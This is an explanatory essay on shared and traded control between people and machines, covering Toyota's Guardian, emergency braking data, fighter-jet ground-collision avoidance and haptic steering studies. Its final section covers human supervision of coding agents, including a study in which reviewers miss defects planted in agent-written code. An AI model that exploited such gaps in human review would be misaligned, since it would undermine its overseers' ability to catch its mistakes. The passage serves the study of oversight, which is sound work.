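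Guardian's "blended envelope control" was meant to do the same for a car. Most of the time the driver would feel fully in charge. As the car neared the edge of the envelope, which changes with the traffic and the road, the system would begin to nudge it back, without control ever switching from one party to the other. The braking filter also intervenes gradually, since it applies 2 m/s² well before it applies 8. A driver can push back against a nudge, which creates other difficulties.

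Ryan Eustice, who led Toyota's research on automated driving, conceded that the job is much harder on the ground. He explained in Mobility Engineering Technology's *As Early Autonomy Questions Roil the Industry, Toyota Hews to Driver-Enhancement Philosophy* that a car's safe region depends on more than the vehicle's physics. The system also has to detect the road, other cars and pedestrians, and predict what they will do.

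Pratt showed what Guardian could do on a test track. In one demonstration, a vehicle pulled out from behind a row of parked cars too suddenly for any car to stop in its lane. Guardian warned the driver, swerved into the next lane and came back. In another, Toyota's engineers used a soft dummy vehicle to recreate a three-car crash that one of their test cars had recorded on Interstate 80. Guardian's best option was to accelerate out of the way.

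An emergency brake can do neither, so a guardian with more options could prevent more crashes. But a needless swerve is more dangerous than a needless touch of the brakes, so the system also has to be right more often. Pratt gave no figure for needless interventions, which, going by the base-rate calculation, would probably be the most useful number to have.

Toyota also planned to fit Guardian to the e-Palette vehicles it was building for transport companies, as a backup for whatever self-driving system those companies chose. A safety filter works the same way whether the command comes from a person or another computer.

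### Guardians that learn when to step in

For a safety filter, someone must write down the limits and a model of how the vehicle moves. An alternative is to learn from examples which actions turn out badly. McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, did this with a method called interventional diffusion assistance. They tested it mainly on Lunar Lander, a simple video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags.

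They first trained an expert program by trial and error to land the craft and to estimate how well any given action would turn out. They then recorded 10 million of the expert's actions, removed all information about where the expert was trying to land, and used the recordings to train a "copilot". The copilot is a diffusion model, the type of AI behind many image generators. It adds random noise to the player's action, then removes noise step by step to produce an action closer to what the expert would do.

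The flags could be in any of nine places, and the copilot isn't given their location. At each instant, the computer uses the expert's estimates to compare the player's action with the copilot's for every possible landing site. It substitutes the copilot's action only if that action is better for all nine, so it doesn't have to guess which site the player wants. The player can drift left, for example, because that may be right for one of the sites, but the copilot steps in if an action will flip the craft over, which is wrong for every site.

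The computer intervenes when the player's action is worse than the copilot's wherever the player might be going, so even a harmless but clumsy move could trigger the rule. Unlike minimal intervention, the rule doesn't require the action to be dangerous, and the computer doesn't look for the safe action closest to the player's.

Eight people played the game without the copilot, with it always on, and with it intervening selectively. They didn't know which version they were playing.

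| | Landed at the goal | Crashed or left the screen | Ran out of time | Landed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Copilot always on | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| Copilot intervening selectively | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The selective copilot was much better than the always-on one at getting people where they wanted to go, and people said it was easier and left them more in control. But it had more than twice as many crashes.

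McMahan and colleagues also proved a version of "do no harm". For a nearly perfect pilot, the expected result with the system is at least as good as the pilot's alone, and for a very bad pilot, it is at least as good as the copilot's alone. Consistent with this, a simulated expert pilot landed every time with selective help, but only 93.3% of the time with the copilot always on. But the proof relies on estimates of how actions turn out, which were poor in unfamiliar situations until the team varied the starting positions in training.

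Lunar Lander is also an unusually easy setting for a guardian. The players crashed on most of their unaided flights, so real emergencies were common and false alarms were a minor concern. Drivers are far better at driving than these players were at landing, so false alarms would matter more in a car.

Checking every possible goal is practical with nine landing sites, but a clinic has no such list of goals to check. AI Consult, the checker in the Kenyan clinics, relies on a language model's general assessment of the record. It can also tolerate more false alarms than a system that takes over the controls, because it can only warn.

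### Emergency braking on real roads

Automatic emergency braking has by far the largest record of any guardian. The best recent figures come from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. The partnership's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) matched the equipment lists of 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states.

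They looked at how often a car ran into the vehicle in front relative to how often another vehicle ran into it from behind, because crash totals alone wouldn't account for some cars being driven more than others. Emergency braking should reduce the first number but have little effect on the second, which roughly measures how much the car is on the road.

By this measure, cars with emergency braking had 49.1% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead. The reduction was 55.3% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 41.8% for those with serious or fatal ones. PARTS suggests that the worst crashes often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which these systems aren't designed to handle. The technology has improved modestly, with the reduction rising from 45.5% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 51.6% for 2021 to 2023.

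The effects are large, and the sample is big enough that chance can't explain them. The method may be biased, though, because a car that brakes needlessly may get hit from behind, and such crashes would enlarge the comparison group and make the system look better than it is. The data also don't show whether the automatic braking was switched on, and every car that had it also had a collision warning, so some of the effect is due to drivers who heard the warning and braked.

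Protection for people outside the car is much weaker. Braking systems that detect pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users by 8.5%, with a margin of error from 3.6% to 13.2%. A pedestrian is smaller than a car and can change direction in a single step, so a detector has less information and less time to react.

Lane systems had small effects too. Warnings alone did not significantly reduce run-off-road crashes, while cars that could also steer themselves back had about 5% fewer. This is only weak evidence that intervening works better than warning, because the margins of error overlap.

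PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) looked for conditions in which emergency braking may do less well. On dry roads, 20.6% of the cars that ran into another vehicle had the system, compared with 38.2% of the cars in the comparison group. On ice or frost, the shares were much closer, at 30.5% and 36.0%. We would expect this if the cars started braking too late for the surface, as in the ice example above, but PARTS cautions that states with more ice may also have more cars with the system. The shares were also closer on curved roads and among older drivers.

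Junctions are another weak point. Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026) reports that the motoring organisation AAA tested four cars from the 2026 model year. The cars avoided collisions in standard junction tests, but three of the four crashed when another vehicle turned into their path.

### The dispute over the US braking rule

Almost every new car in the US now has emergency braking, so the argument is about how well it must work. In 2016, 20 carmakers pledged to fit it to at least 95% of their cars, vans and pickups. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) announced on 2 December that they had met the final target. The pledge was undemanding, because a system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 miles per hour in either of two tests, one at 12 miles per hour and the other at 25.

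A federal rule that NHTSA issued in May 2024 requires far more. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that a new car will have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour, brake automatically at up to 90 miles per hour when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. The carmakers' trade association said it would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers" and challenged it in court in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the following month.

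On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 date stands unless the agency adopts the change, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes the extension sound final. NHTSA said that 2025 vehicle models had struggled in preliminary tests at high speed and in poor light. It also asked for data on false braking and the dangers of stopping unexpectedly.

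Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary, noting that 90% of new cars already have some form of emergency braking. That figure is weak support for the claim, because a car can have emergency braking and still fall well short of the new standard.

The carmakers' complaint about frustrated drivers has some basis in physics. At 25 miles per hour, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² can wait until 0.7 seconds before it would hit a stationary vehicle and still stop in time. At 62 miles per hour, it has to start braking 1.7 seconds before. The driver might still brake or change lanes in that extra second, so the system has to decide on weaker evidence, and more of its interventions will be unnecessary. The false-braking data that NHTSA has requested should help show how many more.

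### Pulling fighter jets away from the ground

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is a guardian that takes over completely, pulling a fighter jet up when it is about to fly into the ground. This can happen even when nothing is wrong with the aircraft. Lockheed Martin, which makes the system, explains on its *Auto GCAS* page that pilots can pass out in hard turns, lose their sense of direction or fixate on a target. The system needs nothing from the pilot, so it works even if they are unconscious.

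According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, 75% of F-16 deaths happen when a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground, and the collision avoidance system can prevent 98% of these. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. The laboratory credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. These are probably the same tally at different dates, since an earlier Lockheed Martin post, reproduced by Defence Blog, gave 10 pilots and nine aircraft.

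The 98% is the developer's own estimate. The tally has no comparison group, so someone had to judge in each case that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That is easier to judge than it would be for a car, because an unconscious pilot in a dive has few other ways to avoid a crash.

The jet's guardian also has an easier job in some respects. The ground doesn't move, and maps show where it is. A needless pull-up usually takes the aircraft into empty sky, whereas a car that stops needlessly may be hit from behind. The hard part is not interfering with a pilot who is flying low on purpose. Air Combat Command, the Air Force's fighter organisation, says the system should activate only when it has to, and the pilot can override it.

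The Air Force has since worked on a companion system that prevents collisions between aircraft, and on combining the two systems. Another aircraft can turn at any moment, so preventing these collisions involves more of the prediction problem that makes cars difficult.

### Do protected people take more risks?

People who feel protected may take more risks and so lose some of the protection. This is called *risk compensation*, and there is some evidence for it. In research that de Winter and colleagues reported, for example, drivers in a simulator went faster with adaptive cruise control, although that system is not a guardian because it does part of the driving. Eustice said that people very quickly come to trust automation too much and "mentally zone out". He saw this as a reason to prefer a guardian, which keeps the driver busy.

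But a guardian could encourage overconfidence. Pratt told his audience that a driver on a slalom course with Guardian switched on never hits a cone, whatever they do with the controls, and that the system would make driving more fun. A driver who learns that Guardian corrects their mistakes might well take bends faster.

The crash figures are the best evidence on the other side. They come from real drivers, so they already include the effect of any extra risks those drivers took. Suppose emergency braking would prevent 60% of crashes into the vehicle ahead if nobody changed how they drove, but drivers with the system got into dangerous situations 27% more often. These crashes would then fall by about 49%, which is what PARTS found. The study can't show whether anything like this happened, but it makes it very unlikely that drivers have cancelled out the benefit.

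Any extra risks drivers take could still cause other kinds of crash. A driver who speeds because they trust the brakes might lose control on a bend, but PARTS counted only the crashes that each system is designed to prevent. The insurance claims that IIHS analysed cover a wider range of crashes, and the 8% reduction for Nissan Rogues with warnings and emergency braking suggests a real overall gain, though a much smaller one than for rear-end crashes alone. However, this is only one model, and the claims exclude crashes in which a car runs off the road and damages only itself.

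Compensation probably depends on how often people notice the guardian. Most drivers rarely feel emergency braking, so they have little chance to learn to rely on it. A system that nudges the car on every fast bend would give them many more chances, so the reassuring record of emergency braking may not apply to it. Toyota could discourage drivers from relying on Guardian by making its corrections unpleasant, but false alarms would then be unpleasant too.

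## When both act at once, and a test of all three arrangements

When Toyota's Guardian nudges the wheel and the driver pushes back, both are steering for a moment. Some designs make this the normal way to drive, so neither has to watch the other and decide when to step in. Engineers mainly combine the two by having software mix their commands or by having both push on the same physical control.

### Averaging two commands

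*Input blending* takes a weighted average of the two commands:

u = (1 − α)u_person + αu_machine

Here u is the command the vehicle carries out, and α (alpha) is the machine's share of the authority. The person steers alone when α is 0, and the machine does when α is 1. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) reviews systems that keep α fixed and others that adjust it while driving, for example when the driver seems to need help.

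Averaging works well when the two commands are similar, but it can cause a collision when there are two good ways to avoid an obstacle. Suppose a car must steer at least 6 degrees left or right to miss a fallen tree. The driver steers 10 degrees left and the machine steers 10 degrees right. Either swerve would be safe, but with equal weights the average is zero and the car drives straight into the tree. If α is the machine's weight and left is negative, the blended angle is −10 + 20α, so the car hits the tree for any α between 0.2 and 0.8.

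Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, address this problem for remotely operated robot arms. Their system reduces α as the two commands move apart, so in the tree example the machine would give way to the driver. But this rule depends only on the size of the disagreement, so a driver who holds the wheel straight because they haven't seen the tree would also get less help, just when they needed it.

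Guler and colleagues therefore add a safety filter after the blending. In simulations, the arm spent less time too close to obstacles and did its task as well as before. Ten people who tried the system in virtual reality said they felt safer with the filter and preferred it. In the tree example, with α at 0.3, the blend would be 4 degrees left and a filter would change it to 6 degrees left. With α at 0.5, left and right would be equally close, so the filter would need another rule for picking a side.

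*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) makes the more basic criticism that, with linear blending, the machine works out its own command without considering the person, and the software combines it with the person's command only afterwards. Even a very good model of the driver would be used too late to change the machine's plan. If the machine had considered the driver's swerve while planning, it could have gone left as well.

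Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided averaging. They used the Lunar Lander game, as the later selective copilot did. Their copilot learned by trial and error to estimate how well each possible action would turn out, given the state of the game and what the player was doing. It rejected any action that was much worse than the best one, then chose the remaining action closest to the player's. A tolerance setting determined how much worse was acceptable. At 0 the copilot always took the best action, and at 1 it accepted anything the player did.

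All 12 people in the study landed more often and crashed less often with the copilot than without it. The player and copilot together landed at the right place more often than the copilot did alone, since only the player could see where that was. But they also crashed more often than the copilot alone, because the player introduced some new mistakes.

Four other people used the system to fly a real drone, which they had to land on a pad with its camera facing an object that only they knew about. They tended to turn the camera first and then let the copilot fly to the pad. In this test, the tolerance was 1 while the person was pressing a key and 0 otherwise, so the person and the copilot were trading control.

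### Pushing on the same wheel

In haptic shared control, the steering wheel itself does the averaging. The motor acts roughly like a spring that pulls the wheel towards the machine's preferred angle, and the driver's arms act like another spring that pulls it towards the driver's. The wheel settles where the two forces balance. If k_p and k_m are the stiffness of the person's arms and of the motor, and we ignore the forces from the road, the angle is

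θ = (k_p θ_person + k_m θ_machine) / (k_p + k_m).

This is the blending formula again, with α = k_m / (k_p + k_m), except that the driver can change α at any moment. If the arms and the motor are equally stiff, each has half the authority. The driver can reduce the machine's share to a quarter by tightening their grip and tensing their arms until they are three times as stiff as the motor, or let the machine steer by relaxing.

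The force also lets the driver feel which way the machine is trying to steer and how hard, and lets the machine detect the driver's resistance. In the haptic system that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested in *Who's the Boss?*, the machine made a new plan every 0.3 seconds, starting from the wheel's current angle. So if the driver had begun to swerve left, the machine's next plan would be more likely to go left too. Two opposite swerves can still cancel out, but the driver and the machine each have a chance to detect the conflict and give way.

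Some evidence suggests that haptic shared control helps drivers avoid obstacles. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on vibrating cues in automated cars, cites a 2011 experiment by Mulder and Abbink in which drivers had 1.4 seconds before contact. They hit the obstacle 15.2% of the time with haptic shared control and 21.2% when steering by hand.

### A test with hidden obstacles

*Who's the Boss?* tested haptic shared control alongside the guardian and the autopilot. Eleven people drove a simulated military vehicle along a winding road at a fixed 36 km/h, with three runs of about 90 seconds under each arrangement. They had to follow the centre line and avoid ten obstacles on it in each run. Each obstacle appeared 40 metres ahead, which left about four seconds to avoid it.

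In every run, the researchers hid two of the ten obstacles from the person (*human faults*) and two others from the machine (*machine faults*). The drivers knew this would happen, but not which obstacles would be hidden.

When the guardian predicted a collision, the motor turned the wheel forcefully to avoid the obstacle, and the driver then steered back to the centre line. The driver pressed a button on the wheel to take over from the autopilot. With haptic shared control, the driver kept both hands on the wheel and the motor steered along with the driver throughout, gently enough for the driver to overpower it.

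The table gives the obstacles hit under each arrangement.

| | No fault | Human fault | Machine fault | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 3 of 198 (1.5%) | 19 of 66 (28.8%) | 0 of 66 (0%) | 22 of 330 (6.7%) |
| Autopilot | 5 of 198 (2.5%) | 4 of 66 (6.1%) | 1 of 66 (1.5%) | 10 of 330 (3.0%) |
| Haptic shared control | 1 of 198 (0.5%) | 3 of 66 (4.5%) | 2 of 66 (3.0%) | 6 of 330 (1.8%) |

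All three arrangements did much better than either the person or the machine alone. People driving without help hit all 66 obstacles they couldn't see, or 20% of the total, and the machine alone also hit 20%. Every obstacle was detectable by the person, the machine or both, so a perfect pair would have hit none.

The guardian's 19 hits on human faults are the most striking result. The machine had detected these obstacles and tried to steer around them, but drivers were often unwilling to let go of the wheel. They saw a clear road and felt the wheel suddenly turn by itself. Some held their course and hit the obstacle, while others gave way so late that they barely missed it. Supervisors of the autopilot had the same blind spots but hit only four of these obstacles, because the machine was already steering and they let it continue.

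Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the autopilot was the arrangement that did badly with machine faults. This finding concerns how people steered rather than how often they crashed, since the car hit only one of these obstacles with the autopilot and two with haptic shared control. When supervisors took over and avoided the obstacle, the car was on average only 8.3 metres from it by the time it had moved a metre off the centre line, compared with 11 metres with the guardian, where the person was already steering. At this speed, the supervisors were about a quarter of a second later. They also swung further from the centre line, because they needed time to realise that the machine had missed something and to press the button.

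The pairs also hit nine obstacles that both parties could detect. Alone, people made no such mistakes in 264 attempts, and the machine made none in 24. At the pairs' rate of 1.5%, people driving alone would have had about four such hits, so chance probably isn't the whole explanation. Adding a partner seems to have caused some crashes, perhaps because one party interfered with the other or relied on it.

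### What if faults were rarer?

In the experiment, each party missed 20% of the obstacles, far more than we would expect on a real road. The overall figures depend heavily on the choice of 20%. We can see how much by holding the hit rate for each type of obstacle fixed and changing how common the faults are.

| Share of obstacles that each party misses | Guardian hits | Autopilot hits | Haptic shared control hits |
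|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (as tested) | 6.7% | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 2.8% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 0.6% |

The guardian beats the autopilot when human faults occur at fewer than about 4% of obstacles, because the guardian's main weakness then matters less. But this reversal depends on a difference of only two hits in 198 ordinary encounters, where the guardian had three and the autopilot five. If the autopilot had also had three, it would have done better than the guardian at every fault rate in the table.

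The hit rates would probably change too. Drivers who expect a fault every few seconds stay alert, whereas supervisors of a more reliable autopilot might become complacent and react even later. Drivers who rarely felt the guardian act might be more startled and resist it harder. The recalculation shows that the ranking isn't fixed, but we can't use it to predict the ranking on a real road.

The ranking is uncertain even for this simulator. There were only 11 drivers, and the overall difference in hits between the arrangements was not statistically significant (p = 0.398). The effect of the arrangement did depend on the type of fault (p = 0.036), and the guardian's poor result on human faults was clearly significant. The haptic system had the fewest hits overall, but six against the autopilot's ten is weak evidence that it is safer.

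The vehicle also couldn't brake. A driver can hold a steering wheel still against a motor, but can't resist emergency braking that way. The problem of drivers fighting the guardian therefore applies mainly to guardians that steer.

### Should a driver be able to resist the guardian?

One solution is to disconnect the steering wheel from the road wheels during an emergency. Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues tested this with 48 drivers in a simulator in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (2020), a study funded by Toyota's research institute. The drivers drove at 60 km/h until a pedestrian, deer or vehicle entered the lane about a second ahead. The machine then swerved to avoid it.

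For a third of the drivers, the machine did not respond to their steering. For the others, the wheel stayed connected, and the motor was either easy to overpower or about three times stiffer. Each driver met eight obstacles that the machine handled correctly, followed by one unexpected failure. For half the drivers in each group, the machine did not respond to an obstacle. For the other half, it swerved into oncoming traffic when there was no obstacle in their lane.

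| | Machine works | Machine does nothing | Machine swerves into traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver disconnected | 0 of 128 hit | 6 of 8 hit | 8 of 8 hit |
| Stiff motor | 6 of 128 hit | 4 of 8 hit | 7 of 8 hit |
| Soft motor | 29 of 128 hit | 2 of 8 hit | 3 of 8 hit |

A driver who can correct the machine's mistakes can also spoil its correct swerves. The soft motor let five of eight drivers escape a dangerous swerve, but it also led to a crash in almost a quarter of the emergencies that the machine would have handled perfectly. The pattern is similar when the machine does nothing and when it swerves falsely, but with so few drivers the differences could easily be due to chance.

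De Winter used these results to argue that the driver should be disconnected. If the machine responded correctly in 990 of 1,000 emergencies and swerved into traffic in the other 10, the expected number of crashes would be 10 with the driver disconnected, 55 with the stiff motor and 228 with the soft one. Disconnecting the driver would still be slightly better if the machine failed in a quarter of emergencies.

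This calculation is weak because it counts failures per emergency. In the experiment, the machine swerved into traffic when there was no emergency, which could happen at any time during ordinary driving. The earlier base-rate example showed that even an accurate detector can raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. If one in 100 of those false alarms caused a swerve into traffic, there would be about 1,000 dangerous swerves for every 1,000 emergencies.

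If the machine handled every real emergency correctly, that would mean about 1,000 crashes with the driver disconnected, 920 with the stiff motor and 600 with the soft one. The soft motor is the best choice when there are more than about 360 dangerous false swerves per 1,000 emergencies. This threshold is very rough because the figures rest on eight drivers per group. Still, a designer needs to know how often the guardian swerves for no reason before deciding how much to let the driver resist.

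### Sharing or trading: a debate

The 2022 paper by de Winter and colleagues grew out of debates they held for their students over ten years. Abbink argued that cars should use haptic shared control while drivers remain responsible for them. De Winter argued for traded control, and Petermeijer assessed both cases.

Abbink blames the familiar problems of supervision on trading control rather than on automation itself. He argues that drivers who can feel the machine steering all the time will learn its limits, stay in practice and be able to correct it without switching it off. In a simulator study he cites, the automation failed just before a bend. Drivers who had been sharing control stayed on the road, while all those who had handed over the steering ran off it.

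De Winter replies that a complete failure just before a bend is very unlikely, especially with a driver who doesn't know the system's limits. He also thinks the everyday benefits of sharing control are small. In one simulator, drivers on a narrow road averaged 7.4 centimetres from the centre of the lane with haptic shared control and 8.7 centimetres when steering by hand. An automated system can keep to the lane better than either, so accuracy is not a reason to keep a person involved.

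This doesn't really answer Abbink, because the main benefit he claims is that the driver is ready when the machine makes a mistake, not that accuracy improves. De Winter has a better objection, which is that when driver and machine agree, the forces on the wheel may be too faint to feel, so the driver can't tell whether the system is on. Petermeijer adds that there is little evidence that physical involvement keeps drivers mentally involved. The Volvo test-track study gives some reason to worry about this, since making drivers keep their hands on the wheel did not reduce crashes, although those drivers were not steering together with the machine.

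Sharing may also bring back some of the problems it is meant to solve. In one simulator study, people drove at 113 km/h with haptic shared control and 106 km/h without it. Abbink accepts that drivers may use the help to drive faster but thinks designers can prevent this. The same study supports him, because drivers stopped speeding up when the system reduced its steering forces above a certain speed.

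They also disagree about how shared control affects drivers' skill. Abbink expects drivers who keep steering to stay in practice. De Winter cites research which found that physically guiding people through a movement doesn't help them learn it and may even hold them back. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) explores haptic shared control as a way to teach advanced driving, and notes that earlier research mainly looked at its immediate benefits. Neither side has evidence from people who have driven for years with a machine guiding their steering.

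De Winter's most practical objection is that the driver's intentions and the machine's plan will sometimes conflict. If the machine starts to overtake and the driver wants to stay in lane, they will push against each other. Abbink answers that the machine can learn from the driver's corrections and adjust its path. De Winter responds that no system can predict a driver's intentions perfectly, and that drivers of cars already on sale trust lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, partly because lane-keeping assistance is uncomfortable.

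Petermeijer reports a direct comparison on a test track, where the same steering software guided a car close past a parked one. With traded control, drivers took over, which switched the automation off. With shared control, they could correct the car's path while the automation stayed on, but they had to push against the motor. Both arrangements were potentially annoying, but drivers preferred shared control. This suggests that an occasional conflict can be more acceptable than having to take over completely.

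The two also disagree about which systems belong in the debate. Abbink leaves out emergency braking because it acts when a person no longer could, and no driver relies on it for normal braking. De Winter accuses him of excluding a successful example of traded control because it doesn't suit his argument. Abbink's exclusion seems fair if the question is who should do the everyday steering. But then de Winter's figures for emergency swerves are little help in answering it either, because they come from a guardian that acts only in emergencies.

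Their positions are closer than the debate suggests. Abbink accepts that traded control is best once the automation is reliable enough for carmakers to take responsibility for it. De Winter wants to hand control to the automation where feasible. Much of their disagreement is about how soon, and on which roads, it will be good enough.

Petermeijer, who takes a middle position, favours trading control in structured surroundings and sharing it where the machine's limits are harder to predict. He expects that even sharing would have to give way to manual driving in the most complex city traffic. This sensibly reconciles the arguments, but the performance curves he draws to illustrate it are hypothetical. A test would have to compare sharing and trading in both simple and complex surroundings, using the same automation.

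### Comparisons since 2025

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* provides part of such a test. Twenty-four people in a driving simulator overtook slower vehicles on a two-way road with oncoming traffic. The car kept a constant speed and steered along a recorded path. In every automated run, the path led towards a motorcyclist that the automation had supposedly failed to detect, and the car gave no warning. Each person drove four runs with haptic shared control and four with traded control.

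Drivers who shared control reacted sooner and left more time before a possible collision. Their peak force on the wheel was also lower. The two arrangements didn't differ measurably in how smoothly the car moved or in how much the driver and motor worked against each other overall.

The longer time to collision is the clearest point in favour of sharing, because the researchers measured it in the same way for both arrangements. They measured reaction time differently. With haptic shared control, a reaction began when the driver's force conflicted with the motor's, but with traded control it began when the automation's authority changed. Some of the difference in reaction time could come from this. They also counted more takeovers with shared control, but they counted each new push against the motor as one, so drivers didn't necessarily need to take full control more often.

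Drivers' comments support both sides of the debate. Some felt more in control when they shared the steering, and more as if they were working with the car. Others felt that the motor was taking control from them when it pushed against their intentions. People felt better understood by the car when there was less conflict at the wheel, so reducing conflict can make people believe that a machine understands them even when, as here, it follows a fixed path and doesn't adapt to them.

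The study describes its results as preliminary. All the drivers were aged 23 to 36 and from one university's community, and they knew that the automation might make mistakes. Neither version was state of the art, and the traded version gave no takeover warnings, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The result fits Petermeijer's view that sharing control helps when a driver must correct the machine quickly, but it doesn't show that sharing would work better than a well-designed system for trading control.

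*Sharing but Not Caring* (Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues, 2025) found no such advantage with a slower machine. People in virtual reality guided a simulated robot through a forest while avoiding pools of toxic waste that it couldn't detect. In the traded version, they could take over with a joystick. In the shared version, they could shift the robot's planned path to one side, and it would include the change in its route and keep steering itself. The shared version was designed this way because, in an earlier design, the robot overrode people's changes once they stopped steering, and some felt they were fighting it.

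Two experiments, with 20 people in each, found no significant difference in workload, completion time or exposure to the waste. In the second, people also had to spot animals along the way, which should have favoured shared control if it left them more attention to spare. Preferences were almost evenly split, with 21 of the 40 choosing traded control. For the main measures, the data were about three to five times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one, which is some evidence that the two arrangements performed equally well.

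The robot normally moved at one metre per second, and its controls had a one-second delay, so nobody could make the instant corrections that drivers made in the car study. People also adjusted the robot's route rather than feeling its steering through their hands. Sharing control may matter less when there is time to take over, though the two studies differ in too many ways to show that time is the reason.

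## The two arrangements with language models

When a language model writes code or checks a diagnosis, one party produces a change or a decision and the other reviews it, usually with more time than a driver has. The two don't share a control like a steering wheel, so the supervisor of a coding agent steps in by rejecting an edit or typing a new instruction.

Extra time doesn't help a supervisor who sees nothing wrong. Anyone watching the road can see a car drift out of its lane, but a billing program that ignores refunds runs normally, and nobody may notice until a customer complains. People can undo most of these mistakes. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through the company's public interface were irreversible (emailing a customer, for example). But someone has to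 find a mistake before they can undo it, and by then other work may depend on it.

The machine may also have more knowledge of the task than the person supervising it. Almost any driver can tell that a car is heading for a wall, but someone who asks an agent for a program they couldn't have written has no such clear way to judge the result. In the guardian arrangement, the machine's knowledge lets it catch mistakes that the person wouldn't recognise, but also makes it harder for the person to tell when the machine is wrong.

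### Reviewing code that looks right

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people supervise a coding agent. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each did six short tasks. In each task, they asked the agent to write a function, and could then read the code, run it on their own examples, edit it or question the agent. The code had to pass a set of automatic tests before they could submit it. The researchers warned them that the tests covered only basic functionality.

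The researchers also controlled what the agent wrote. In two of the tasks, its code was correct. In another two, the code had a silent defect, meaning it broke one of the requirements but passed the tests. In the remaining two, the code failed the tests and a comment explained what was wrong.

People fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the study had a result (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed (79%), they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

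Most of them had done some checking. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, and even a sensible test with a cancelled charge would miss it. To catch the mistake, the person had to enter a charge and an equal refund and notice that the total wasn't zero, or read the code. The table shows how far people got across all the silent defects.

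| What the person did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as running the example again | 23 |
| Investigated a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the person never checked anything specific to the task. Unlike drivers who look away from the road, these people were looking at the work, but they hadn't identified what might be wrong with it.

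Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. They also spent more of that time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish success from failure. People had some sense of how hard they had looked, since those who fixed only one of the two silent defects generally rated themselves as more thorough on that one.

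Programming skill helped people fix the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect, and people who often delegated long tasks to AI were no more thorough or successful than those who rarely did. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the percentages are rough. But the pattern makes sense, because choosing the refund test requires knowing how billing code goes wrong, and a person can use an agent for months without learning that.

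A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a single success may have restored people's trust, which would mean they became complacent very quickly.

This result comes from only six people in the second group, and it is oddly low. If their extra care had only worn off, they should have returned to the usual rate, but they fixed one in 11, compared with about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure. The defects also varied in difficulty, with fix rates ranging from 8% for one to 75% for another. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but a few weak programmers in such a small group could still have produced it.

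Showing people how their solutions had actually performed may have helped more. The researchers did this after three tasks, and in the next three, people fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36 in the first three. More of their checks exposed the defect, though they didn't check more often. Practice could explain some of the improvement, because no comparison group went without the results.

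One participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. Professionals reviewing their own company's code would have more reason to be careful, but they would also have far more code to review.

### How people supervise agents at work

Anthropic's records of its coding agent, Claude Code, show how people supervise when nobody has planted a defect. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving its individual actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that lasts until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

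Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, instead concluded that experienced users don't intervene much more often, even though they give the agent more freedom.

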